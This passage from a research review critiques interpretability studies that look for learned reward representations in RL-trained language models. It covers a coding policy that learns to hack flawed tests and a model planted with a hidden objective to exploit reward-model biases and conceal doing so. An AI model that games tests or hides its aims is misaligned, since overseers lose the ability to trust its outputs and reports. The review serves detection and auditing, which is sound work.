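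Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts. This is a serious gap for reward probes. If training on the VADER reward made an existing sentiment feature respond to "not great", the crosscoder could still list that feature as shared, even though a researcher would be looking for exactly that change.

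Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each network, so that a reserved feature cannot help rebuild the other network's activations. In simulated data with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts that only one network had, but usually also produced more false positives. They consider the extra false positives acceptable in safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than inspecting a harmless one. False positives are a bigger problem when testing where a reward representation came from, because a sentiment feature wrongly listed as new would look like a learned reward. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) applies the same design to reinforcement learning and traces the use of software tools to one feature.

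### What reinforcement learning changes

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data. One copy imitated a teacher's complete solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement from whether its final answers were right. Using crosscoders, they found many features specific to the imitating copies but few specific to the reinforcement-trained copies, which mostly gave different weight to features they shared with the starting model. The crosscoders used the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so the number of new features is doubtful. The contrast between the two kinds of training is more credible because the same fault affected both.

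They next looked for features that explained why the reinforcement-trained copies did better on general questions. On questions that the starting model got wrong and the trained copy got right, they selected features that were more active in the trained copy. Across all five tasks, 50 features met this criterion in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B. Setting these features to zero made the trained copies miss 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the task and the model. Forcing them to a high value made the starting models answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly.

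The choice of questions makes these results look stronger than they are. Before any intervention, the trained copy scores 100% on these questions and the starting model scores 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the trained copy's score and raise the starting model's. If an intervention made the starting model guess at random among four choices, it would appear to fix 25% of the model's errors. Intervening on random features that are equally active would show how much of the effect is due to the selected features.

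Du and colleagues used one SAE for the whole course of training. They pooled activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics, trained the SAE on the pool, and measured how each feature's average strength $\bar{a}_f$ changed between the start and the final step $T$:

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. The features that became stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas, and the breaks between steps. Features for the people, objects and units in the problem became weaker.

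The policy had mainly learned to present answers in the required form. The share of answers in the required wrapper rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, and the share that were both wrapped and correct rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. When Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations, 60.0% of answers were wrapped and 19.2% were both wrapped and correct, slightly above the trained policy. Another 2,000 training steps improved the mathematics itself, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

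They selected features whose average strength followed the reward from checkpoint to checkpoint, and found much the same formatting features. This is weak evidence of a link, because the reward mostly rises during training and so will correlate with many things that drift, as a slowly changing action-value does. A training run with random rewards would show which features grow regardless of the reward.

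The wrapper helps an answer earn its reward, so a probe that relied on these features would be reading something that training had strengthened and that affects the output. But the features seem to produce the rewarded format, and the experiment doesn't show that they estimate the reward an answer will earn. If most reinforcement learning works this way, a learned reward is more likely to involve existing features whose strength or use has changed than a feature found only in the policy. A search limited to new features would miss those changes.

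### Coding policies with a flawed test score

Beigi and colleagues combined several of these designs in a study of coding policies. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems, using as the proxy reward the fraction of the incomplete tests that its program passed. The testing software had three known weaknesses that made hacks possible. The main run did not use the gold reward for training.

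The share of proxy tests passed climbed to 0.86. The gold score peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while hacks rose to about 65% of answers. Beigi and colleagues asked whether, before this happened, the policy had learned to judge whether a program is correct, predict whether it will pass the tests, and identify the weakness that explains any difference. They measured each ability in three ways.

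- **Stated reasoning.** Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the reasoning that the policy wrote while solving a problem and scored it from 0 to 5.
- **Answers to questions.** The policy received a fixed set of problems and programs and answered questions about them, which the same judges scored on a similar scale. The paper calls these questions "direct probes", but they involve no probe in the sense of a model fitted to activations.
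- **Activation directions.** Beigi and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each question, just before the policy answered. They subtracted the average activation for low-scoring answers (0 or 1) from the average for high-scoring ones (4 or 5).

The policy's reasoning treated the hacks as correct in 82% of cases at step 40 and 14% at step 200. It described them as failing the task in 11% of cases at step 40 and 74% at step 200. A correlate in the programs can't explain this shift, because both checkpoints were given the same programs.

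The answers to questions crossed a threshold for judgements of correctness at about step 27, for predictions about the tests at step 47, and for knowledge of the weaknesses at step 103. Frequent hacking began at about step 164. The activation measure crossed its thresholds for the same three at steps 22, 43 and 96. These small leads over the answers depend on where one sets the threshold for each measure.

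They also combined the three question scores into one, the share of fixed hacks on which the policy scored at least 4 on every question. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a high combined score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low combined score reached only 25% over the same interval. The combined score is a useful warning sign, but the comparison holds only the current hack rate fixed, not the training step. Checkpoints with high scores probably come from later in training, closer to the point where hacking rises sharply.

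### Activations that predict the policy's own answers

The activation directions separated high-scoring answers from the rest with held-out AUCs of 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for predictions about the tests, and 0.85 for knowledge of the weaknesses. On kinds of exploit not used to compute the directions, the AUCs were 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81. With shuffled labels, the AUCs were close to chance.

These are good results, but the labels are the judges' scores for the answer that the policy is about to give, not the proxy or gold reward. The activation just before an answer is likely to contain a lot of information about that answer. The judges also had instructions not to use test results, and the scale gives high scores to clear and specific answers whether or not they are true. A policy that confidently calls a hack correct, and gives reasons, can get a high score for assessing correctness. An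 AUC of 0.90 therefore means that the activations predict whether the policy will discuss the tests in specific terms. A test for an estimate of reward would check whether the same activations predict which programs the tests accept.

The activation and question measures are not independent because they use the same prompts, judges and answers, so their agreement adds little evidence. The stated reasoning is somewhat more independent because it comes from a different situation, though the judges are the same. It also omitted about a third of the knowledge of weaknesses that appeared in the answers.

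The ablation is the best evidence that the directions affect hacking. Removing all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions computed from shuffled labels. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop, because coding accuracy in a setting without the flawed evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction associated with coding success lowered that accuracy to 0.44.

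But programs that passed the flawed tests and solved part of the problem also became rarer, and ordinary failures became more common. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions are involved in behaviour that depends on the evaluator, and they do not present the ablation as a clean remedy. The directions could contain an estimate of what the tests will accept or just knowledge of how the tricks work, and removing either would reduce hacking.

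### Switching the reward during training

At step 180, when the combined question score was 0.74 and the hack rate was 0.40, Beigi and colleagues copied the policy and continued training the copies on different rewards. They kept asking about the same hacks, but the reward such programs would earn in training changed.

| Reward after step 180 | What the hacks now earn | Combined question score at the end |
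|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests, unchanged | High reward | 0.78 |
| All three weaknesses repaired | Little | 0.73 |
| Complete tests (gold reward) | Almost nothing | 0.71 |
| Random reward | As much as any other program, on average | Close to 0.15 |

Under gold reward, the hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, while the question score stayed near 0.73. If the score measured the reward that the policy currently expected for these hacks, it should have fallen too. It may have stayed level because the questions are about what "a limited proxy evaluator" would accept, and the right answer to that doesn't depend on what the policy is now training on. The score seems to measure what the policy knows about flawed tests, and the policy can keep that knowledge without using it. Differences between models also support this reading. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a higher final score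 than the 14B Qwen model (0.82 against 0.78) but a lower hack rate (0.48 against 0.65).

After 80 steps of gold reward, they put one copy back on the flawed tests. Its hack rate returned to 0.25 in 22 steps, whereas the original run took 164 steps to reach that rate. The policy had evidently kept something that made hacking easy to resume, perhaps knowledge of the tests or a suppressed habit that a few rewarded hacks could revive.

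Random reward also reduced hacking, to between 0.04 and 0.07, but here the question score fell from 0.74 towards 0.15, the level Beigi and colleagues give for an honest policy. They conclude that the knowledge survives under a consistent reward and decays under an inconsistent one. If training included the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, that penalty could also explain the drop. Random rewards push the policy in no consistent direction, so the penalty would gradually pull it back towards the starting model and undo much of what it had learned, whether or not this concerned reward. Testing the same copy on other skills it learned in training would show whether it had lost only this knowledge.

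Beigi and colleagues' results best fit a response to the reward in the copies where they repaired two weaknesses and left one. After 60 steps, 49% to 61% of answers exploited the remaining weakness, depending on which one was left, and these hacks made up 85% to 91% of all hacks. Scores on questions about that weakness rose 12 to 17 steps before the hacks did. A general tendency to cheat would not predict such a specific change.

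All the reward-switch results on the policy's knowledge come from its answers to questions, so they do not show that a probe on its activations would follow the reward. Beigi and colleagues had already computed the activation directions and could apply them unchanged to each copy of the policy. A direction that tracked the current reward should give lower readings for hacks under gold reward, even if the policy could still explain how the hacks work.

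### A planted objective

Researchers usually don't know what a policy has learned about its reward, so they can't easily check a method for finding out. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues (a different group from Luke Marks and colleagues, who built the film-review probes) addressed this by planting an objective in a model. They trained it to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. One investigation used an SAE trained on the same documents that were used to plant the objective.

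Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing about fifty biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then used DPO to reward each answer for every applicable bias it exploited, leaving out five biases. Finally, they trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

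DPO also made the model exploit the five omitted biases more often. Habits learned one at a time would not produce this, so the model had learned something more general. But it had still learned about those five biases from the documents, so it may have learned to act on whatever the documents described rather than to seek reward in particular.

In a further test relevant to that possibility, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model made-up news articles that attributed a new preference either to a reward model or to another source, such as an academic reviewer. A model that pursues reward should follow a preference more often when the article attributes it to a reward model. For Llama the difference was small and the confidence intervals largely overlapped, though a version based on Anthropic's Haiku model had shown a gain of 11 percentage points over training. Another researcher later collected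 2,250 responses from the Llama version and found no evidence of a difference. It is still partly unclear what the model learned, even though its developers know what they tried to train into it.

Sheshadri and colleagues examined the model with an SAE that another group had trained on the original Llama. They summed each feature's activity on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn and looked at the twenty most active features. One of these was also active wherever the model exploited a bias: on needless decimal places, the populations of countries, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. These have little vocabulary in common, so a single pattern in the wording is unlikely to explain the feature's activity. The feature was also active on the planted documents.

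In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, including machine learning. Training seems to have repurposed an existing feature, as we would expect from the studies of reinforcement learning. A judge who saw only the feature's description from the original model would probably have rejected it as irrelevant to reward.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not ablate the feature, and they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditor who didn't know the answer. The released model would be a good place to compare a probe with an SAE. A researcher could fit a probe to the number of biases an answer exploits, leaving the five omitted biases out of its training data, and see whether the probe relies on this feature. The probe should then predict the reward for the omitted biases in the trained model but not in the original.

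### Planted and natural rewards

Success on a planted objective may not carry over to ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models, each trained on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The paper averages the difference in activations before and after training over the first five tokens of unrelated web texts. Adding this average to the trained model's activations made the model write text resembling its training data. A GPT-5 agent that could see such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

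They suspect overfitting, because each model's training texts all share a subject and a constant shift in the activations helps with every text. Mixing in ordinary pre-training text removed most of the trace, though some models then learned their intended objective less well. They warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

The warning applies to the planted reward objective, since its first stage used a large set of documents about one subject. Those documents also described what reward models prefer. A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning gets no such description, and the reward affects it only through the size and direction of its updates. The coding policies are closer to ordinary reinforcement learning because they had to discover the weaknesses by trial and error, although the experimenters had chosen weaknesses they already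 understood.

A failure on a planted objective is therefore more informative than a success. If a probe and an SAE don't agree on a reward that the developers described to the model at length, they are unlikely to do better on one that the model had to infer. If they agree, the next step is to repeat the test with the planted documents diluted by ordinary text, and then without documents, using only a model trained on a known reward and a matching copy trained on a random reward.
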